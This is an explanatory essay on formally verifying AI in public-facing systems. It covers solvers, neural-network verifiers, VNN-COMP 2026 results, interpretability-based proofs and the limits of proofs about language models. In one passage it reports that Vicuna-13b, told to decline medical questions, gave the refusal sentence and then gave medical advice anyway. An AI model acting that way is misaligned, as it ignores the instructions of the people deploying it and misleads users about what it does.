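# Formal verification of AI in public-facing systems: why it is hard, and what it can guarantee about social outcomes

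## What a formal proof about a public AI system says

Formal verification is the use of mathematical logic to prove that a system has a stated property in every case that the statement covers. Engineers developed it for computer chips and ordinary software, and its early successes included device drivers and the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use it. Public agencies have brought artificial intelligence into decisions about benefits and parking fines, a trend that Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, describe as intensifying. When a supplier offers such an agency a "formally verified" system, the claim is far stronger than a test report in that it covers every case within the statement, not just the cases tested,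 but it is narrower than the phrase suggests because it covers only the stated property.

In an invented example, a city runs a benefits assistant that handles 100,000 applications a year. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, exchanges messages with residents and extracts the facts of each case. A rules module written by programmers computes eligibility from those facts. A risk model trained on past cases ranks applications for review. Caseworkers decide which applications to refuse. The language model and the risk model are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote.

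### The system, its environment and the property

A verification task has three inputs. The system S is what we want to verify, described precisely enough for a computer to analyze. The environment model E states the assumptions about inputs, users and surroundings. The property Φ (phi) is what S should always satisfy, and its precise statement is called the specification. Logicians write the claim as E, S ⊨ Φ, which means that S has the property Φ whenever the assumptions in E hold. Wing notes that the environment model for a device driver might be a model of the operating system, while the one for a self-driving car would have to include traffic, roads and pedestrians.

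In the benefits assistant, S might be the single line of the rules module that approves anyone with an income up to $2,000 a month. E might be the assumption that the income passed to that line is a whole number of dollars, zero or more. Φ might be that nobody with a recorded income above $2,000 qualifies. The proof is trivial, but it applies only when E holds. If the language model records −1 when a resident gives no income, the line approves her because −1 is less than 2,000. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't cover this case because the language model, which lies outside this S, broke the assumption that income is zero or more.

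A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return one of three answers. "Proved" means that Φ holds in every case E allows, provided the verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. A counterexample is a concrete input on which the property fails, and a programmer can run it to reproduce the failure. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory, or that its methods could not settle the question. An unknown result is not evidence of a fault, but a supplier should not report it as a near-success.

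### Why testing cannot do the same work

A tester checks the income line by running it with incomes of $500, $1,500 and $2,500, and sees two approvals and a refusal. If the programmer had typed "less than 2,000" where the rule has "up to 2,000", all three tests would still pass, but a resident who earns exactly $2,000 would lose her benefit.

A better tester would try the boundary, and if income were the only input, she could try every whole-dollar amount up to a high limit. But real eligibility depends on more facts than that. Ten facts with a hundred possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. The advantage of formal verification, according to Wing, is that it removes the need to check inputs one by one, which nobody can finish for large or infinite sets of cases.

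Testing still has an advantage over proof because it runs the actual system, including its database, web forms and language model, whereas a proof applies to the descriptions written down as S and E. A test of the whole assistant might well have found the resident with an income of −1. Neither method by itself shows whether eligible families receive the money.

### How a solver reaches its answer

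Take a slightly more interesting property of the income line: a rise in income never turns a refusal into an approval. The general name for such a property is monotonicity. It concerns two incomes at once, so a verifier has to reason about pairs. Write x for the lower income and y for the higher. The property fails if some pair meets all of these conditions:

- x ≤ y (the second income is at least as high as the first)
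- x > 2,000 (the line refuses the first)
- y ≤ 2,000 (the line approves the second)

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The constraints here are unsatisfiable, meaning they cannot all hold, because if y is at most 2,000 and x is no greater than y, then x is at most 2,000, which contradicts the second condition. Any violation of the property would have to satisfy these constraints, so the solver proves that no pair of incomes violates it, without testing individual pairs.

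*Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a survey article on SMT solvers, describes two parts that work in turn. The first is a SAT solver, which handles pure true-or-false logic. It guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. The second part handles arithmetic or some other mathematical theory. For the income line, the SMT solver replaces the comparison "x ≤ y" with the letter p, "x ≤ 2,000" with q and "y ≤ 2,000" with r. The constraints require p to be true, q false and r true. The SAT solver finds no contradiction, because it doesn't use the arithmetic meaning of the letters. The arithmetic part then checks the comparisons themselves, finds that p and r together imply q, and returns this as an extra constraint. The SAT solver now has no options left and reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable.

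On larger problems the exchange may repeat thousands of times. SAT solvers can handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, according to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. But no known method is fast on every formula, which is one reason "unknown" remains a possible answer.

Now suppose the city adds an incentive to work. Anyone who earns more than $2,400 may deduct a fifth of those earnings before they are compared with the limit. The solver, given the new rule and the same property, might return x = 2,300 and y = 2,450. A resident on $2,300 gets no deduction and fails the test. A resident on $2,450 deducts $490, counts as earning $1,960, and qualifies. A tester who tried $1,500, $2,300 and $3,000 would have seen nothing odd. The solver's result doesn't show whether the programmer misread the policy or the council adopted a strange one.

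Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, applied this method to a working set of rules. An assessor scores up to 62 of an AI project's security controls from 0 to 3, and the rules turn those scores into a level, also from 0 to 3, for how feasible each known kind of attack is. With 62 controls, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ possible score sheets. Huang and colleagues asked a solver to find two score sheets in which stronger controls led to a higher feasibility level, and to find a score sheet to which no rule applied, leaving the assessor without an answer. The solver found no counterexample in 302 such queries, which also covered two other properties. This shows that the rules are coherent, but not that the levels match what attackers can do, because people wrote the mapping from controls to attacks. Huang and colleagues also state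 that a feasibility level is not a probability.

A precedent closer to a benefits office comes from the French tax authority, which computes household income tax with code written in its own language, M, and has published that code. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* gives M a formal semantics, an exact mathematical account of what each instruction does, and tests it against data from the authority. It also presents a prototype, built on SMT solvers, that infers general properties of the tax computation. The prototype is some way from routine use, but the computation studied is a real national one.

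Solvers can also check a single case, where the desired result may be "satisfiable" rather than "unsatisfiable". Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, studied the reasons that agencies give to applicants for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. One rule makes a household ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. In one case, the agency ended a single person's benefit because their gross income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit. The solver found the rule, the facts and the decision satisfiable together, so the stated reason was consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver returned "unsatisfiable" and identified the provision in conflict. "Unsatisfiable" is the hoped-for result in the monotonicity proof, where the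 constraints describe a violation, but in the CalFresh check they describe a justification, so the same result means that the justification fails. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that it does not mean the agency decided wrongly about the person.

A solver alone cannot prove some properties, such as a claim about households of any size or about a computation that repeats an unlimited number of times. For these, specialists use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a proof. A person or another program has to supply the steps, so this method takes more work than running a solver. Specialists often combine the two tools, because a proof assistant can pass routine steps to a solver while the author of the proof works on the structure of the argument.

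### Three reasons why people cannot tell what a system is doing

The income line is easy to verify partly because anyone can read it. Much of the benefits assistant is opaque, meaning that people cannot tell why it gives the outputs it gives. The word "opacity" covers at least three different problems.

One is secrecy, where the city, or the company that sold it the risk model, keeps the code, data or contract from outsiders. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that public systems typically use technology from private organisations and datasets from various sources, so even experts struggle to see how the systems work.

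Another is an unstated purpose. The city may publish everything it has and still be unable to tell a resident what the risk model is meant to find. A model that ranks cases by "risk" could be tracking fraud, honest mistakes on the form or likely overpayment. Murray-Rust and colleagues, drawing on work by Brauneis and Goodman, list an algorithm's public purpose and the plans for validating it among the matters that often stay obscure.

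The remaining difficulty is specific to learned components. A neural network, the most common kind, stores what it has learned as long lists of numbers called weights. Anyone with access can read the weights, but reading them doesn't reveal why the network behaves as it does. Wing compares such a network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, though she acknowledges that the comparison is crude.

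Machine learning does not cause all of these problems. Many benefit programmes, including CalFresh, rely on decision trees and caseworkers' discretion, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla trace their opacity to layered regulations, frequent policy changes, and procedures that applicants never see. A city that replaced its risk model with a paper checklist would no longer have unreadable weights, but it could easily still have the other two problems.

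Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people who call a computer system inscrutable usually examine the machinery when they should question those who built and deployed it. An agency that deploys a risk model has decided that the model is adequate for ranking cases. It had, or should have had, reasons for that decision, and outsiders can demand them even if nobody can follow the arithmetic. Kroll's example is online advertising. It is hard to tell why a person saw a particular advertisement, but companies measure and maintain their advertising systems closely because they make money, so the missing explanation is a design choice. Computers are also deterministic, so in his view an operator who cannot reconstruct an earlier output where the public needs it has committed malpractice.

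This argument seems right as a response to secrecy and unstated purposes, but less complete as a response to unreadable weights. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned models are hard to understand, but replies that the operator chose to use one and that careful validation matters more than seeing the mechanism. This settles who is responsible, but a caseworker still can't learn from it why one family's application was ranked first. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers, and he holds that critical evaluation should reject it. It should, but someone must first discover that the model relies on clothes, which may be difficult when its weights are unreadable.

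The usual remedies address different problems. Disclosing code, data and contracts reduces secrecy, but Kroll considers the release of source code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Murray-Rust and colleagues warn that technical releases are often hard for the public to follow and give people nothing they can act on. If the city published the risk model's weights, a resident would know no more about her own case. When a system's purpose is unstated, the remedy is to write down its requirements and record who set them and which alternatives they rejected. Explanations of individual outputs are meant to make up for unreadable weights, but they are risky because a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and people tend to trust what comes from a machine. Audits that compare inputs with outputs can find harm even when the system is secret and its weights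 are unreadable, though they are not guaranteed to reveal the whole mechanism.

Formal proof is an unusual remedy for unreadable weights because it does not require anyone to understand them. If the network is small enough for present methods, a verifier might prove that changing the surname on an application never alters its risk score, while the rest of the model's behaviour stays as obscure as before. Proof does not help with an unstated purpose, because the city has no good way to choose the property Φ until it has decided what the risk model is for. Secrecy can also undermine a proof, since an outsider who cannot confirm that the model in service is the system S in the proof must take the city's word for it.

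## How neural networks are verified, and where the methods stop

The benefits assistant's risk model is learned, but it is still a fixed computation, so a verifier can analyze it much as it analyzes the income line. The main obstacle is the model's size. If it is a neural network, even a small one, it contains thousands of either-or steps, and a proof has to cover every combination of them that an input could trigger.

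### A network small enough to verify by hand

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In the networks that verifiers handle best, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The weights are fixed after training, so a verifier can treat them as constants.

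Take a network with one input x, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The environment model is that x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take:

- x and −x both lie between −1 and 1.
- ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) therefore both lie between 0 and 1.
- y, their sum, lies between 0 and 2.

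The bound is sound, since y never exceeds 2, but too loose to prove the property. The calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The verifier therefore returns "unknown".

The verifier can make progress by splitting the problem at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0 because −x is never positive, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the verifier has proved that y ≤ 1.5.

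### Tighter bounds first, then more splits

Leading verifiers try to avoid splits by using sloping lines in place of fixed limits. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Applied to both neurons, this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel because the lines are functions of the input that the neurons share, so this method proves the property without any split.

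Lines alone can't always prove a true property. Suppose we want to prove that y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.6 over the same range. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Because the second ReLU is subtracted, the verifier needs a line that stays below it, and any line a·(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice, a = 0.25, only gives y ≤ 0.75, which is too loose. If we split the range at x = 0, both neurons output 0 in the left half, so y = 0 there. In the right half, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the slope a = 0.5 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so y ≤ 0.6 holds over the whole range.

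Bound propagation carries such limits through a network layer by layer. Branch and bound is a wider procedure that splits a case whenever its bounds cannot settle it, then computes new bounds for each part. A verifier may split the range of an input, as in these examples, or split on whether a particular neuron receives a positive or a negative total. Many tools also run a quick search for counterexamples, because a single one rules out a proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these steps on graphics processors. The α refers to its search for the best slopes, and the β to its method of feeding the conditions from each split back into the bounds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

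### Why the number of cases explodes

A neuron is undecided when its total could be positive or negative for the inputs being considered. Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten have up to 1,024. The networks in ACAS Xu, a standard test set, issue turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course. Each has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

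A verifier rarely checks more than a tiny fraction of these combinations, because good bounds settle many at once and others cannot occur. The first attempts to verify the properties of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported that three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds for each property.

Even so, there is reason to doubt that any tool will be fast on every network. In the 2017 paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving the true-or-false formulas that SAT solvers handle, and no known method solves all of those formulas quickly.

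The connection exists because a network can imitate such a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. Subtracting the outputs of one such neuron per clause from 1 gives a network that outputs 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, which mean neither true nor false. To rule these out, the network also subtracts ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output 1 could therefore solve every formula of this kind quickly too.

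NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how long a verifier will need on a given risk model. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were satisfiable, and four tools solved all 100 instances.

### What the 2026 competition asked

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools in the main track, on 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 instances in total. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark are meant to total at most six hours. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

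A correct proof or counterexample scored 10 points, an incorrect result lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. A tool that guessed would therefore have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points overall. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which prevents a benchmark with many instances from dominating the result.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved, of 3,373 | Incorrect results |
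|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
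| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes that smaller contest, which had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The number of entrants has clearly grown, but growth in capability is harder to measure because the benchmarks change. The 2026 organisers list a fixed set of benchmarks for year-on-year comparison among their ideas for the future.

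The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of instances, but this figure does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a network from ordinary use. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Several proposers of other benchmarks, however, removed the easiest instances to make their benchmarks harder, and the time limits were short.

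### Large networks with narrow questions

The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set during training). Its benchmark has 18 properties to prove. Each property specifies a photograph and a set of permitted changes, ranging from altering one pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 input values, and holds if none of those changes can make the network misclassify the photograph. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

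This is a real achievement for a network with 138 million parameters, but the proofs cover only a few photographs and images close to them. They don't establish how VGG16 classifies any other picture, so they don't show that tools can verify networks of this size in general.

The transformers in the contest were much smaller. A transformer is a type of network, common in language and image models, that combines information from different parts of its input through a step called attention. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made two image transformers shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. They have two and three layers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and correctly sort about 60% and 62% of test images into ten categories. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within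 100 seconds each.

A transformer is harder to verify than a ReLU network of similar size because of softmax, the function inside attention that turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. A ReLU neuron depends on one total, whereas every softmax weight depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose three parts of an image carry the values 0, 1 and 2, and the verifier needs the lowest weighted average that attention could produce, knowing only that the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2. The lowest average must occur with every exponential at one end of its range, which leaves eight combinations. The paper proves that only four need checking, those that assign the larger exponential to none of the values, the lowest one, the lowest two, or all three. These give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8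 and 1, so the lowest is 0.75. For K parts, the method takes K + 1 calculations instead of 2ᴷ.

The gain was substantial on easy tasks. With a permitted pixel change of 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8% for small attention models that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and from 0.1% to 1.2% for models that had to recognise all ten digits. The exact solution removes the imprecision at one step, but a verifier still loses precision before and after it.

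Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. The 2026 contest included image classifiers that Kaulen had trained to be provably robust. With a permitted change of 2/255 per pixel, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly and was proved robust on 66.0%. With a change of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and was proved robust on 35.5%. Even on networks trained to be easier for it to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

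### Most of these proofs concern one input at a time

The VGG16 and transformer properties are examples of local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change a model's answer. For an input x₀ and a permitted change ε, the verifier must show that the model assigns the same class to x₀ and to every input x that differs from it by at most ε in each component. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes this kind of robustness as the property that verification researchers have studied most.

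For the city's risk model, a proof of local robustness might establish that one resident's application stays out of the review queue if her recorded income changes by up to $20. This could be useful because incomes on forms are often slightly wrong. But the proof covers only her application, so the city would need a new proof for each of the 100,000 applications it receives a year, and could start each one only after the application arrived. A robust answer can also be wrong. If the model wrongly flags a family, a proof may show only that it would still flag them after a small correction to the form.

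Proofs about whole ranges of inputs also exist, mostly for small networks. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of the possible positions and speeds of two aircraft. Another benchmark requires safety properties to hold for every state of a controlled machine within set limits, though its networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. A risk model that uses a few dozen facts about an application could be close to this size. Whether a proof succeeds would depend on the model as well as the tool. Still, the city could reasonably ask its supplier to try to prove a property over all applications, such as monotonicity in income, before settling for local robustness around a few.

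Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's older specification language could not express directly. The 2026 contest introduced a new version that can. One new benchmark tests monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample in every one of its 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of how the proposers chose the instances, so the result may not be typical. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a network has a sensible-looking property just because nobody has noticed a violation.

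### When the verifier is wrong

The published counts of incorrect results in the table combine false "proved" results, which could let a faulty system into service, with invalid counterexamples, which mostly waste an engineer's time. Agate's 955 incorrect results are less alarming than they look, because its developer attributes many of the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 were on the sentence classifiers.

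SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values near the most promising samples. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, without attempting a sound proof. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. This may be a reasonable way to look for faults, but a buyer told that a model has passed a "verification tool" should ask whether the tool is sound.

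The counts can also miss errors. The organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no comparable check for a "proved" result, which generally stood unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalty. Its method may be better, but it seems unwise to treat the perfect score as established. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images for which a strong search found a counterexample, and they caution that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks.

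It would be better if the verifier produced a proof that a small, separate program could check, as proof assistants do. Researchers are working on this for neural networks, and the organisers say their longer-term goal is to require such proofs from all entrants.

### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Mathematics uses real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers usually store floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

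A network adds up thousands of products, and the rounding error depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor and the software library. Two machines with identical weights may therefore produce slightly different outputs. The difference is normally tiny, but it matters when an output lies close to the limit in the specification. Many verification algorithms treat the arithmetic as exact, so they can prove that an output never exceeds 1.5 while the running program returns 1.5000001.

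Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output in a fixed software environment. If that output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.

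Some developers account for rounding inside the proof. Researchers at the French institute CEA-List describe their tool, PyRAT, as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but do not extend the claim to graphics processors. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that their soundness theorems hold for real numbers, while their main experiments used standard floating-point software. For a risk model, a simple precaution is to prove a stricter limit than the city needs, by more than any plausible rounding error. The supplier should also state which arithmetic the proof assumes and which hardware and software the live system uses.

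### Whether understanding a network makes proof easier

In the first example, someone who notices that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the distance of x from zero can prove the property in one line, with no bounds or splits. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's weights, what procedure it carries out. Knowing that procedure might let them write much shorter proofs for larger networks too.

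Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention layer, which they trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The task has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. By studying the weights, they found that attention favours larger numbers, that the attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and that the network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

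The property they set out to prove was a minimum accuracy over all inputs, which is a statement about the whole model and not about the surroundings of one case. They wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on the explanation to different degrees, and measured each proof's length by the arithmetic operations needed to compute it. Three of them show the range:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
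|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also simplify parts of the model, and assume the worst about the rest | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem that if this kind of transformer is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full input. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third strategy reduces the work by a further factor of 16, but the proved accuracy drops to 70%, even though the models themselves were still almost perfectly accurate. When the explanation matched a model's weights more closely, the proved accuracy was higher for the same length of proof.

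The main obstacle was the part of each model that the explanation left out, which looked like small random noise. A proof isn't valid if it merely assumes that this noise cancels out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately and assumed the worst combination of the unexplained parts, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful. The models had only one layer, whereas most networks in use have many.

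Later researchers used the method partly to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A better explanation leads to a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. Testing explanations may be the method's more practical use at present, because it lets researchers compare explanations that all sound plausible. A person still had to write each proof strategy by hand.

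*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to remove that manual step. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Given a crosscoder, a general procedure can in principle construct a proof for any model the crosscoder describes. The procedure calculates a limit on the difference between the model and its description at each layer, and uses that limit to calculate the next layer's. But a layer can magnify errors from earlier layers. If each of ten layers could double the error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10, even before the layers added errors of their own. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the procedure gave informative limits for individual parts of layers, but none for the whole model.

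Other researchers have used verifiers to check whether explanations of a network's behaviour are true. Hadad and colleagues studied circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly account for a particular behaviour. They connected an image network and a copy of its circuit to the same input, then used α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. Circuits that researchers had identified from samples alone could fail after tiny changes to the image.

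Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a similar check to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and to the simpler networks used as readable stand-ins for its layers. They computed how far a stand-in could differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. The gap was substantial at every layer and tended to be larger in later ones. Training a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven gap by about 90% at one layer, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features in the explanation were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings. Ladner and Althoff analysed each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, and the results cannot yet be combined into one proof.

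A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise finds a clear gap between explaining a model's mechanism and guaranteeing its safety. If a supplier explains to the city how its risk model works, the explanation may suggest a property worth proving or a group of cases worth testing, but someone still has to do the proof or run the tests.

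## Why language models that answer the public are harder still

The city's risk model turns a few dozen facts into one score, whereas the language model in the benefits assistant turns any message a resident might type into a written reply. The language model is also far larger, but size is only one reason why proofs about it are so much harder.

### Nobody has a formula for a good answer

Verification requires a property that a computer can evaluate. Suppose a resident writes, "My sister is moving in next month. Will I lose my benefit?" The correct reply depends on whether the rules count the sister as part of the household, what she earns and when she arrives. A helpful reply also explains how to report the change, in words the resident can follow. Two caseworkers could write different replies and both be right. Nobody knows how to write a specification that accepts every good reply and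 rejects every bad one.

The city could instead specify wording, such as a set disclaimer in every reply to a medical question. A computer can easily check for the disclaimer, but a reply that contains it can still be bad. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) instructed Vicuna-13b, an open language model, to answer any medical question with a single sentence declining to give medical advice. In several cases the model produced the sentence and then gave explicit medical advice anyway.

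Another option is to define a good answer as one accepted by a judge, either a person or a second model. Any guarantee then concerns the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A solver can do some of the judging where someone has written the relevant legal rules in code, but it still needs an accurate translation of the reply into logic.

### Text has no natural small change

Local robustness makes sense for incomes because $2,300 is close to $2,301 and far from $9,000, but sentences have no such scale. "My son lives with me" and "My son lived with me" differ by one letter but describe households of different sizes. "There are two of us, me and my boy" shares few words with the first sentence but gives the rules module the same household size. A verifier that allowed one letter to change would require the same answer for the first two sentences, which should get different answers,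 and would miss most rewordings that keep the meaning.

Researchers usually get around this by turning each sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. They use a sentence encoder, a neural network trained to give sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors. The verifier then tries to prove that a second network, a classifier, gives the same answer at every point in a box around a sentence's vector.

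The sentence classifiers that Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition come from a benchmark of this kind, SafeNLP. Some must recognise when a user is asking "are you a robot?", and others must recognise medical questions. The robot question matters because lawmakers have proposed requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. People can ask it in many ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?"

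Casadio and colleagues studied how much such proofs cover, using the same two kinds of question. Their proof covers a classifier that takes 30 numbers and has about 4,200 parameters, but not the encoder that supplies the vectors, which has 22 million. They drew a box around each training question's vector that allowed every number to move by up to 0.005 in either direction, and then a wider box that allowed 0.05. They also altered the questions automatically, for example by misspelling, dropping or reordering words, and counted how many of these landed in any of the boxes.

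| Questions | Permitted change | Boxes proved | Altered questions inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | 0.005 | 88.67% | 2,821 of 144,500 (1.95%) |
| "Are you a robot?" | 0.05 | 0% | 55,592 of 144,500 (38.47%) |
| Medical | 0.005 | 97.86% | 10 of 11,209 (0.09%) |
| Medical | 0.05 | 5.00% | 3,194 of 11,209 (28.49%) |

The verifier proved nearly all the small boxes, but they contain almost no questions that a user might type. Every box contains infinitely many points, and hardly any of them are vectors of sentences. Wider boxes contain many more real questions but are much harder to prove. Making a box ten times wider in each of 30 dimensions makes its volume 10³⁰ times larger, and the classifier is likely to change its answer somewhere in the added space. A supplier could truthfully report only the 97.86%, but Casadio and colleagues call that result "mathematically sound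 but pragmatically useless".

The researchers did better by altering a question in several ways and drawing the smallest box that held all the resulting vectors. For the robot questions, boxes built from word changes were about as large as those with a permitted change of 0.05, but they held 47.67% of the altered questions. The verifier used for the table succeeded on only 1.80% of these boxes. A more exact one, Marabou, succeeded on 11.69%, and on 45.12% after the researchers trained the classifier on the worst points they could find inside such boxes.

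In their last experiment, they added rewordings written by Vicuna-13b and counted only the boxes that Marabou had verified. At best, these boxes contained about 22% of the altered robot questions and 71% of the altered medical questions. This is progress, but the boxes seem to have been built around these same altered questions, so they may well contain a smaller share of new users' questions.

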